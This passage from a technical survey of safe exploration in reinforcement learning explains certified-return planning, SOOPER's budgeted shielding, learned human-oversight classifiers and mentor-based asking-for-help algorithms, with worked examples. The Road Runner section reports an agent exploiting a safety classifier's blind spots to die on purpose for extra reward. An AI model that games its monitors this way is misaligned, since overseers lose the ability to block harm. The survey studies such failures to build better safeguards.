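Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking this requirement is NP-hard by using a well-known puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each met when at least one of three statements is true, and the question is whether some combination of true and false statements meets them all. With 50 statements there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and no known method solves every such puzzle efficiently. They turn each condition into a row of three squares. To get home, the robot has to pass through one square in every row, and it can leave a square only if the matching statement is true. The robot considers every combination equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home only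 if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to check whether such a trip was safe would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

They avoid the difficulty by using a stricter requirement that is easy to calculate. In one of their test grids, squares have heights from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Before one drop, the agent knows that the way back crosses a square it hasn't seen. That square would block the path at one of its five possible heights, so the true chance of getting back is 80%.

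A planner that simply averages the possible environments gets this wrong. In the average environment, each attempt to cross the square succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, the square is either passable or not, and further attempts don't help. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore add a negative correction for every uncertain move:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P − p)],

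where P is the unknown probability of reaching a particular next state, p is its average under the belief, and the sum is over next states. Here the agent either crosses or stays put. Each outcome contributes 0.2 × (−0.8) or 0.8 × (−0.2), which is −0.16 in both cases, so the correction is −0.32. If v is the certified chance of getting back, then

v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v,

which gives v = 0.6. The method overestimates the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two, 40% instead of 20%, but this is an error on the safe side.

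The algorithm first calculates, for every square, the best policy for returning and that policy's certified chance of success. It then looks for the policy that lets the agent learn the most about the terrain while keeping the certified chance of return at or above δ. Standard methods can solve both problems efficiently. The agent takes one step, updates its belief with what it sees, and repeats both calculations.

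### The rover in the crater

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
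|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as it did with the strictest requirement in the table. Caution can therefore speed up exploration when a trap would otherwise end it. But a requirement of 0.98 calculated from the average environment did no better than having none, and a requirement of 1 made exploration impossible. The best result came from a setting that accepts up to a 30% chance of never getting back.

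The total risk can also be higher than the setting suggests. The algorithm treats the rover's current square as home and replans after every step, so it allows the same risk again each time. If 50 of the 15,000 steps each carried an independent 2% risk of getting stuck, the rover would have only a 36% chance of never getting stuck.

Which slopes count as safe also depends on the limit the designers choose. For the Mars Science Laboratory rover, Moldovan and Abbeel used a climbing limit of 5 degrees, the steepest slope it could climb without slipping. Turchetta and colleagues put the same rover's maximum at 30 degrees and used 25 in their tests to be cautious. A 20-degree slope could therefore trap the rover under the first limit but not the second.

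### Counting outcomes and judging confidence

Looking only a few moves ahead reduces the computation needed. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but doesn't know where its moves will take it. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each outcome. A *Dirichlet distribution* converts these counts into a belief about the true probabilities.

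The agent then works backwards from the unsafe states it can see to estimate the risk of entering one within the next m moves. It assumes that after the proposed action it will always choose the action it believes to be safest. It also estimates the variance of this risk, because two actions can have the same estimated risk based on very different amounts of data. Suppose one action has led to a fall in 1 of 10 counted outcomes and another in 10 of 100. Both have an estimated risk of 10%, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for the first and 3 for the second.

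Mitta and colleagues turn the variance into a level of confidence using Cantelli's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. The agent can be at least 92% confident that the well-tested action has a true risk below 20%, but only 55% confident that the less-tested action does. An agent that requires 90% confidence would therefore reject the less-tested action.

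The variance calculation is approximate, so the resulting confidence level is too. The method also misses dangers more than m moves away, so looking ten decisions ahead would not be enough for the car speeding towards the curb. The original delivery robot couldn't use the method, because its sensors don't detect the drop.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

GoOSE uses an upper bound to decide what is worth investigating and a lower bound to decide what is safe. Algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes can treat reward and cost similarly, with the agent assuming the highest reward and the highest cost consistent with its data. The agent is drawn to promising routes because it is optimistic about reward, but it is also pessimistic about cost, so it doesn't use a route until the data show that the cost is acceptable.

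Bura and colleagues (2022) proved that this combination can be safe throughout learning in problems small enough for a table of states and actions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents that balance several goals, such as speed and energy use. Both of that paper's main algorithms require a known policy whose expected cost is also known and is strictly below the limit.

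The agent again explores within the gap between this cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3 per trip, the known policy costs 0.1, and a new route is estimated to cost at most 0.9. The robot can then take the new route on a quarter of its trips, because 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. If data from those trips lower the upper estimate to 0.5, the share rises to half. Once the estimate falls to 0.3, the robot can use the new route every time. The set of permitted policies grows as the robot learns, like the certified stretch of the corridor.

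Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this approach produces zero constraint violations during learning. Accidents can still happen, because the constraint limits only *expected* cost. They also describe a version for designers who don't know a safe policy, which learns one first. Its total violation stays below a constant however long the agent trains, but the harm comes at the start, when the agent has learned least.

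ActSafe, which Yarden As and five co-authors published in 2025, applies the same principle to larger problems, including control from camera images. It replaces the table with a learned model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent first explores without regard to reward, going where the model is most uncertain, provided the pessimistic cost is acceptable. It learns the task afterwards. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticises this two-stage approach because the robot may perform poorly while exploring. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the quality of the final policy, not the reward lost during exploration.

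### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, from January 2026, introduces SOOPER, which explores and learns the task at the same time. It starts with a *prior policy*, a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data. Unlike a backup policy that only brakes, the prior policy can already do the task, though not very well.

SOOPER keeps a set of **plausible models** of how the environment responds to actions. After n episodes, a model f belongs to the set if

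|f − μₙ| ≤ βσₙ

for every state and action, where μₙ is the current best prediction and σₙ its uncertainty. A model also has to have passed this test after every earlier episode, so the set can only shrink. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks on the same data and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty.

Next, SOOPER needs a **pessimistic cost**, the most that the prior policy could cost from the current state onwards. Checking every plausible model would take too long, so SOOPER uses the best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

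Q_C(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (cₜ + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)].

Here the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the prior policy. If λ is large enough, the result is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

Before each move, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost ahead. If the sum is below the budget, the robot carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over, and in the safety proof it stays in control for the rest of the episode. Suppose the cost so far is 6, the pessimistic estimate is 5 and the budget is 10, with discounting already included. The sum is 11, so the prior policy takes over.

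This switch comes in time because the 5 is the cost of taking the proposed action first. One step earlier, the corresponding sum was below 10 and already included the cost of following the prior policy from then on, so switching now keeps the expected total within the budget.

Part of the 5 may reflect a lack of data. Suppose 3 is predicted cost and 2 is a penalty for uncertainty. If the robot knew the area perfectly, the penalty would be zero and the sum would be 9, so the robot could continue. The penalty shrinks as the robot collects data nearby. Once it falls below 1, the sum is below 10, and the robot may take the same action in the same situation.

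The learner trains inside the learned model, where it can take any risk. An imagined episode ends early if it reaches a point where the switch would happen in reality, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. If the prior policy would earn 20 points from there and the learner can find a route worth 35 that doesn't trigger the switch, it has a reason to take that route. SAILR instead applies a fixed penalty that the designers have to choose. SOOPER also gives the learner a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, while the switch limits how far it explores in reality.

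### The theorems and the race car

The safety theorem for SOOPER states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. A second theorem covers regret, the reward lost compared with the best safe policy over all N episodes. It grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N,

up to a constant, where Γ measures how much the robot can still learn about the environment from its data.

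This bound may not be very informative for runs of realistic length. Regret can't grow faster than N, so the bound is informative only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Even if Γ were the natural logarithm of N and the constant were 1, the bound would not drop below N until about two billion episodes.

The experimental results don't depend on this bound. The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, with five runs per task. They trained each prior policy in an altered version of the environment and then continued training in the correct one. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. It matched or outperformed SAILR and two standard constrained methods whenever those methods also stayed within their limits. It also stayed within the limit on a task that used camera images and on a navigation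 task where the prior policy was learned from two million recorded transitions.

Further tests show the value of a prior policy that can do the task. When the researchers halved the target's radius in a navigation task, making it harder to find, agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. An agent that began with the prior policy and used simple braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. When the researchers no longer ended imagined episodes early, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks because it never learned that its plans would trigger the switch.

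SOOPER also trained a policy on a physical remote-controlled car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres. The policy made 60 decisions per second. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy. In another test on the same car, the prior policy was learned from 25,000 real transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while keeping the cost within the limit.

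These are averages. In the simulations, the researchers usually estimated each policy's cost from 128 trips, so a few trips could have had high costs even if the average was low. On the car task, the cost of touching a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so the budget allows some gentle contact.

### When the certificates fail

All these guarantees depend on information the robot can't fully check by itself. In the corridor, the designers said the margin changed by at most 2 degrees per metre. If it actually falls by 4 degrees per metre, it reaches zero after 1 metre, but the robot has certified 2 metres as safe. Measurements in the safe area may not reveal the error, since the floor could be almost level there and drop steeply just beyond. A more cautious limit of 8 degrees per metre would protect the robot, but it could then certify only half a metre at first. SOOPER's proof also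 requires known limits on how quickly the dynamics, the reward and the cost can change.

The uncertainty estimates must be *calibrated*, meaning that the true environment lies within the stated bounds as often as it should. Neural networks all trained on level corridors may make the same wrong prediction at the stairwell, so SOOPER would add almost nothing for uncertainty there. The researchers found the estimates reliable in their tests, but the theorem assumes calibration and doesn't prove it.

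The experiments also use a different penalty for uncertainty than the proof does. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β at 3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, the proof requires a penalty weight λ of about 8,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add almost 9 to the cost of every step, so with a budget of 10 the prior policy would take over almost immediately. In the experiments, λ is an adjustable setting. On one task, higher values kept the cost within budget more reliably, while lower values improved performance.

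Every method in this section also needs a safe place or policy to start from. SOOPER's prior policy has to stay within the budget in every model that was plausible before learning began. If the designers didn't include the true building among those models, for example because nobody told them about the stairwell, the guarantee doesn't apply. SOOPER did tolerate some error in experiments. It stayed within its limits when the researchers randomly disturbed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range in either direction, a disturbance the prior policies had never experienced.

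SOOPER learns in episodes, and each reset restores the full budget, so the permitted harm still adds up over many trips. The designers can't prevent this by setting the budget to zero, because the sum of past and future cost could then never be below the budget. The prior policy would control every step, and the robot would never try anything new. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lists learning without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states as future work.

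## Human intervention and asking for help

SOOPER and the other methods that expand a safe region need information about danger before training starts. A person can also supply it during training. A colleague who walks beside the delivery robot and stops it at the stairwell keeps it from falling, even if the stairwell isn't on any map or in any rule. The colleague could be an *overseer*, who watches everything the robot does and blocks dangerous actions, or a *mentor*, who does other work until the robot asks for help and then shows it what to do. A mentor spends less time on the robot than an overseer does, but the robot has to be able to tell when to ask.

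### A classifier trained on vetoes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had an overseer supervise agents learning three Atari games. Before each move, the overseer sees the situation and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The researchers relied on the overseer's judgment rather than a formal definition of catastrophe. The overseer was to block actions that would be unacceptable even at the start of training and allow those that were merely bad.

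An agent may need 100 million steps of training, far more than anyone can watch. The program therefore records every situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to make the same decisions, which makes it a shield based on examples instead of a written rule. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaces the overseer.

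The Blocker may slow the agent's learning by stopping harmless actions, but missing a catastrophic action lets the harm happen. Saunders and colleagues therefore chose a low threshold for blocking and accepted some needless blocks. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw roughly the first four hours of training, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

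Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when used on other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### How the agent got round the Blocker

Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where the agent can earn more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because that part of the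 screen looks different from the positions in its training data.

They then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and trained the Blocker again. This cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 without oversight. At that rate, the agent still dies about 100 times in a million frames.

The agent found the Blocker's errors by chance, through random exploration. Whenever it died in a way the Blocker missed, the extra points made it more likely to do the same again. Optimisation exploits the errors of a safety critic in the same way. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back whenever the agent's behaviour has changed so much that the old examples no longer represent it.

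### Why the Blocker has to stay

It would be convenient if the agent eventually learned to avoid catastrophes and no longer needed the Blocker. To find out, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still *attempted* a catastrophic action, which the Blocker then stopped. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it picked actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one:

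| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 |

The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when it had stopped learning and no longer chose at random. Random choice alone can't explain the attempts, because an agent that always took its most probable action but kept learning made more of them. The network was forgetting what it had learned, and the learning agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered the game.

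Penalties without blocking didn't eliminate catastrophes either. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers set the penalty higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate, much like the deep Q-networks of Lipton and colleagues. An agent therefore needs the Blocker for as long as it is learning.

### What the oversight costs

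The overseer has to watch until the Blocker has seen enough examples of catastrophic actions. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to look at for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

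The estimate was this low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophes. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent this careful, the researchers would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to collect the same 120 examples, or about 110 days without a break. A Blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent starts out safer. One could skip the Blocker for such an agent, but nobody would know whether its caution carried over to the new task.

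Rare hazards create the same problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a character can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need a year or more to watch that many frames. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they consider the limit of human speed, it would take about 116 days without a break. They conclude that their version of the scheme wouldn't work for more complex environments.

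They propose several ways to reduce the human time needed. The agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is there to block them, which lowers ρ. The overseer could explain what makes an action catastrophic, so that the Blocker needs fewer examples. Or the overseer could take a break while the agent is somewhere familiar and return when it approaches a new area, but this requires a way of calling the overseer back that never misses a new hazard.

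### Catastrophes that need an earlier veto

The overseers in these games needed no skill, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can always turn back just before the forbidden zone. Losing a point is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer would have to understand the game well enough to recognise when a loss is about to become unavoidable. Similarly, intervening in the final metre is too late to stop the car heading for the curb.

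Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) were among the first to combine the overseer with a learned model of the environment, in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. According to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, this method checked only the current state and action. Their own method, MBHI, simulates several steps of the current policy before each move, and a classifier trained on human labels checks each simulated step for danger. If it finds any, a planner chooses an action that leads away from the danger while there is still time.

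In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a puck moves towards a target at up to 0.025 units per step and must not enter a forbidden area. In the easy version it can stop within one step. In the hard version it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. Xu and colleagues adapted the scheme of Saunders and colleagues to their tasks and gave it the same classifier and planner as MBHI. The adapted scheme prevented catastrophes in the easy version, but not in the hard version or in three other tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged robot. MBHI had almost no catastrophes in either version of the puck task. In the other three tasks it had some, but far fewer than the other methods.

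The labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and about five for the four-legged robot. Each label took only around a tenth of a second because the overseer just had to mark the obstacle itself, not judge where the danger began. Xu and colleagues also kept ρ low by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and by withholding the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent didn't learn to stay away too soon.

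The simulation has to run far enough ahead to cover the stopping distance, and someone has to choose the number of steps to simulate for each task. Simulating further than that made little difference to safety. The method also depends on the learned model, which is trained on little data at the start.

### A mentor who answers questions

Plaut and colleagues replace the overseer with a mentor. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent never learns how risky any action was, so the mentor's answers are its only source of information about danger.

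Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, because an agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor but never becomes independent.

An agent that doesn't always ask must apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call the condition that makes this possible *local generalization*. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any two situations x and x′

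|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The left-hand side is how much the agent's chance of survival in situation x changes if it copies what the mentor did in x′. For example, if L is 0.01 per metre and the mentor drove east from a spot 30 centimetres away, driving east from the agent's position adds at most 0.3 percentage points of risk compared with what the mentor would do there.

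Whether the condition holds depends on how one describes the situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a description based only on size would make two very different cases look almost identical. The unmarked stairwell causes the same kind of jump in risk for a robot that knows only its position, but not for one whose description includes images from a downward-facing camera.

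### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent can't in general be both safe and independent. If it asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value, in some environments. In these environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is certain to avoid one.

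The proof uses many small risks. In an example run of a million steps, the agent asks for help 1,000 times. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. We divide the range into 10,000 equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is right. The right action has no risk, while the risk of the wrong one rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. This satisfies local generalization with L = 1, because the risk changes only gradually. But since both actions are harmless at the edges, the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the next.

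With 1,000 questions, the agent gets an answer in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving the run.

The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so mild that the agent would survive 88% of the time. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask in every section. The result holds even if the agent knows L and every situation in advance.

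### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

This environment is so hard because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern. Real mentors usually follow simpler rules, such as "turn back wherever the floor tilts by more than a certain angle". Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's and isn't too rich.

They measure richness in two standard ways. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. The tilt rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no angle makes the mentor turn back on the gentler of two slopes and carry on up the steeper one. For the environment with the coin tosses, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning that no narrow range of situations comes up far more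 often than it would if all situations were equally likely.

If the situations can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, the proof requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary could force on an ideal learner when one policy in the set is always right. The tilt rule does not meet this requirement, because an adversary can always present another slope between the steepest one known to be safe and the gentlest one known to be unsafe.

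The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies with a weight for each. Every step goes as follows:

1. With some fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the situation and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. It then picks a candidate according to the weights and looks up the action that candidate would take.
3. It searches its records of answers in unfamiliar situations for the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.

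Step 1 keeps mistakes rare, and step 3 limits the harm each one can do. If the candidate would drive east and the mentor has never driven east anywhere nearby, the robot stops and asks for help. If the mentor has driven east from a nearby spot, local generalization caps the extra risk.

Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then go to zero as the planned run gets longer. The convergence is slow. If two numbers describe each situation and the run lasts a million steps, the formulas make the agent ask at random on about a quarter of all steps. The guarantee also depends on local generalization. Without it, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can't reliably avoid all mistakes even when the situations are smooth and the VC dimension is finite.

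### From survival to high reward

A robot that only has to survive can do so by staying in the mail room. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Russell and two co-authors, 2025) extends the earlier result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps and no resets. It does this in three steps, each turning an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

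In the easiest problem, the agent predicts the mentor's action and is always shown the correct action afterward. Suppose some algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs. In the **first reduction**, the agent asks the mentor on only 10,000 randomly chosen steps out of a million and learns only from those. Since these steps are a random 1% sample, 20 mistakes among them correspond to about 2,000 mistakes in the whole run.

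None of these mistakes has mattered so far. The second reduction makes them potentially catastrophic and adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations. If the agent acts only within a centimetre of a relevant answer and L is 0.001 per metre, each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, so the 2,000 mistakes together add at most 2%. But the agent has to ask more questions, because covering a 50-metre corridor at this spacing takes about 5,000 answers for each action.

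The **third reduction** adds reward and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never observes how safe its actions were, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would not have ended up". The agent's chance of being in any given set of good states is therefore never much lower than the mentor's. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the total regret for catastrophe is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 points per step by being in worse states and at most 0.01 points in total by choosing worse actions. Over a million steps, this adds up to at most about 10,000 points.

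The result also requires similar situations to lead to similar next states when the agent copies the mentor. It applies to environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice.

### The cost of describing the world in detail

Covering a corridor took 5,000 answers per action. A square floor of 50 by 50 metres would take 25 million, more than the number of steps in the run. Each additional variable used to describe the situation, such as speed, load or wheel angle, multiplies the total.

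The final bounds reflect this. With n numbers per situation, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and, for the reward, a logarithm. Dividing by T gives the share of steps on which the agent asks. If we set the constants to 1, the shares look like this:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
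|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

At ten decisions per second, 10²² steps would take about 30 trillion years. When the input consists of two numbers, the new algorithm asks for help on 10% of steps, compared with 25% for the earlier one, although its bound on the risk of catastrophe shrinks slightly more slowly. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so for a robot that relies on a camera, the theorem shows only that the agent would eventually become independent.

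*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* states that its algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Besides the problem of dimension, the algorithm requires the agent to measure perfectly how far a situation is from its past experience. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem in machine learning, and an agent that wrongly considers the stairwell familiar won't ask about it. Starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space.

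The algorithm also ignores the reward it receives and learns only to imitate its mentor, so if the mentor always takes the long way to the desk, the robot will too.

### Agents that reason about the mentor

An agent could do better if it held beliefs about how the world works and treated the mentor's actions as evidence. Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the mentor behaves in it. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under *every* hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs.

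This solves the problem of the two unmarked doors in one step. The robot can't rule out that either door leads to the fatal stairwell, so it delegates to the mentor, who would never open the door that does. The mentor opens the left door, and the robot discards the hypothesis that the stairwell is behind it.

The mentor must never take an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, and must take a best action with at least some small probability. They don't have to be good at the task. If there are several safe routes to the desk and the mentor chooses between them at random, the agent can learn that all of them are safe and then always take the shortest. The agent can therefore outperform its mentor, whereas the algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* isn't designed to.

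Kosoy measures the length of a run by the horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on the average loss per step halves and the typical number of delegations at most doubles. The bound on the loss also grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so even if everything else in the bound were 1, the horizon would have to exceed 10¹² steps before the bound became meaningful. The list of hypotheses must also include the true building and the mentor's true behaviour.

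Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models, which can include every environment a computer could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among those models.

For example, the robot might have three main models of an unexplored east wing:

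| Model | Belief | Value of going east | Value of the known route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Slightly longer short cut | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Open lift shaft | 6% | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.85, the first two models are enough. The worst case for going east is 0.8, so the robot goes east. With β at 0.95, the model with the lift shaft is also included. The worst case drops to 0.01, so the robot keeps to the known route.

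Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new on its own, so the mentor does the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It hands control to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking for help goes to zero and that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

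That performance result compares policies from the agent's current position, so an agent that had already fallen down the stairs could satisfy it. Safety comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. For any such event within a chosen limit of complexity, the designers can set β high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the event will never happen unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't need to describe the event, or even think of it. No other method considered so far offers this guarantee for hazards that everyone overlooked, such as a forgotten stairwell.

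But the theorem applies to harmless new events as well as disasters. If nobody has ever delivered a parcel by the east wing, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will wait for its mentor to do it first. The protection also ends once an event has happened, so if the mentor drops a parcel down the stairwell even once, the theorem no longer covers dropped parcels.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can compute this agent's beliefs in the general setting. Kosoy keeps the calculation finite by restricting the agent to finitely many hypotheses and states. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs only distances between situations, not beliefs about the world, but it has to ask more questions as a result.

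### Mentors who make mistakes

All of these guarantees depend on how good the person's answers are. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so if the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with zero regret does too. Small risks add up, so over a long enough run even a careful mentor may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, and an agent that matched the mentor would still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, it may be better to do without it.

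Kosoy's agent is more sensitive to a mentor's mistakes. It treats anything the mentor might do as safe, so the theorem requires a mentor who never takes a ruinous action. A person who steps into the stairwell once in a million times fails this condition, and the agent could conclude from that one step that the edge is harmless.

Overseers make mistakes even under good conditions. In the Road Runner experiment, researchers who knew exactly what to look for labelled the frames, and the game ran slowly, yet correcting their labels and retraining reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. While the overseer is on duty, each missed veto is a catastrophe. If an agent attempts 120 catastrophic actions and the overseer misses 1% of them, more than one gets through on average. To have a 99% chance of catching them all, the overseer could miss no more than about 1 in 12,000.

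### Mentors who answer too late

A person needs time to react. The overseers in Pong took 0.8 seconds per observation, and they could slow the game down. Saunders and colleagues rule out human oversight for inherently fast tasks, and note that slowing down other tasks may make learning too slow to be useful. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in 0.8 seconds, so an overseer would have to spot the danger 49 metres from the curb instead of 31.

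In all the theories of asking for help, the mentor is available at every step and answers before anything else happens. Saunders and colleagues describe a less strict arrangement, in which the program blocks any action that seems to lead somewhere new and sends it to a person, who judges it when they have time. This would work for the delivery robot, which can wait in the corridor for an hour without harm, but not for the car, which would hit the curb while waiting.

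### Mentors who cannot judge the action

A person may also be unable to see that an action is dangerous, which Cohen and Hutter raise as an objection to overseers in particular. An agent may propose a complicated sequence of actions that the overseer doesn't recognise as disastrous, even though the overseer would never have carried out such a sequence themselves. For example, a colleague who doesn't know that someone has polished the ramp would see nothing wrong with the robot driving onto it. But if the robot asked for the way to the desk, the same colleague might well point it along the corridor, because everyone goes that way.

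Demonstrating a safe action is easier for a person than judging whether an agent's action is safe, because a mentor needs only one approach that works, whereas an overseer has to recognise every approach that doesn't, including ones nobody has tried. This advantage lasts only while the agent stays close to what the mentor has shown it. An agent that plans beyond the mentor's example, as Kosoy's does, may combine actions that are each safe on their own, and its safety then depends on whether its hypotheses describe the consequences correctly.

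## Training in simulators, on recorded data and in sandboxes
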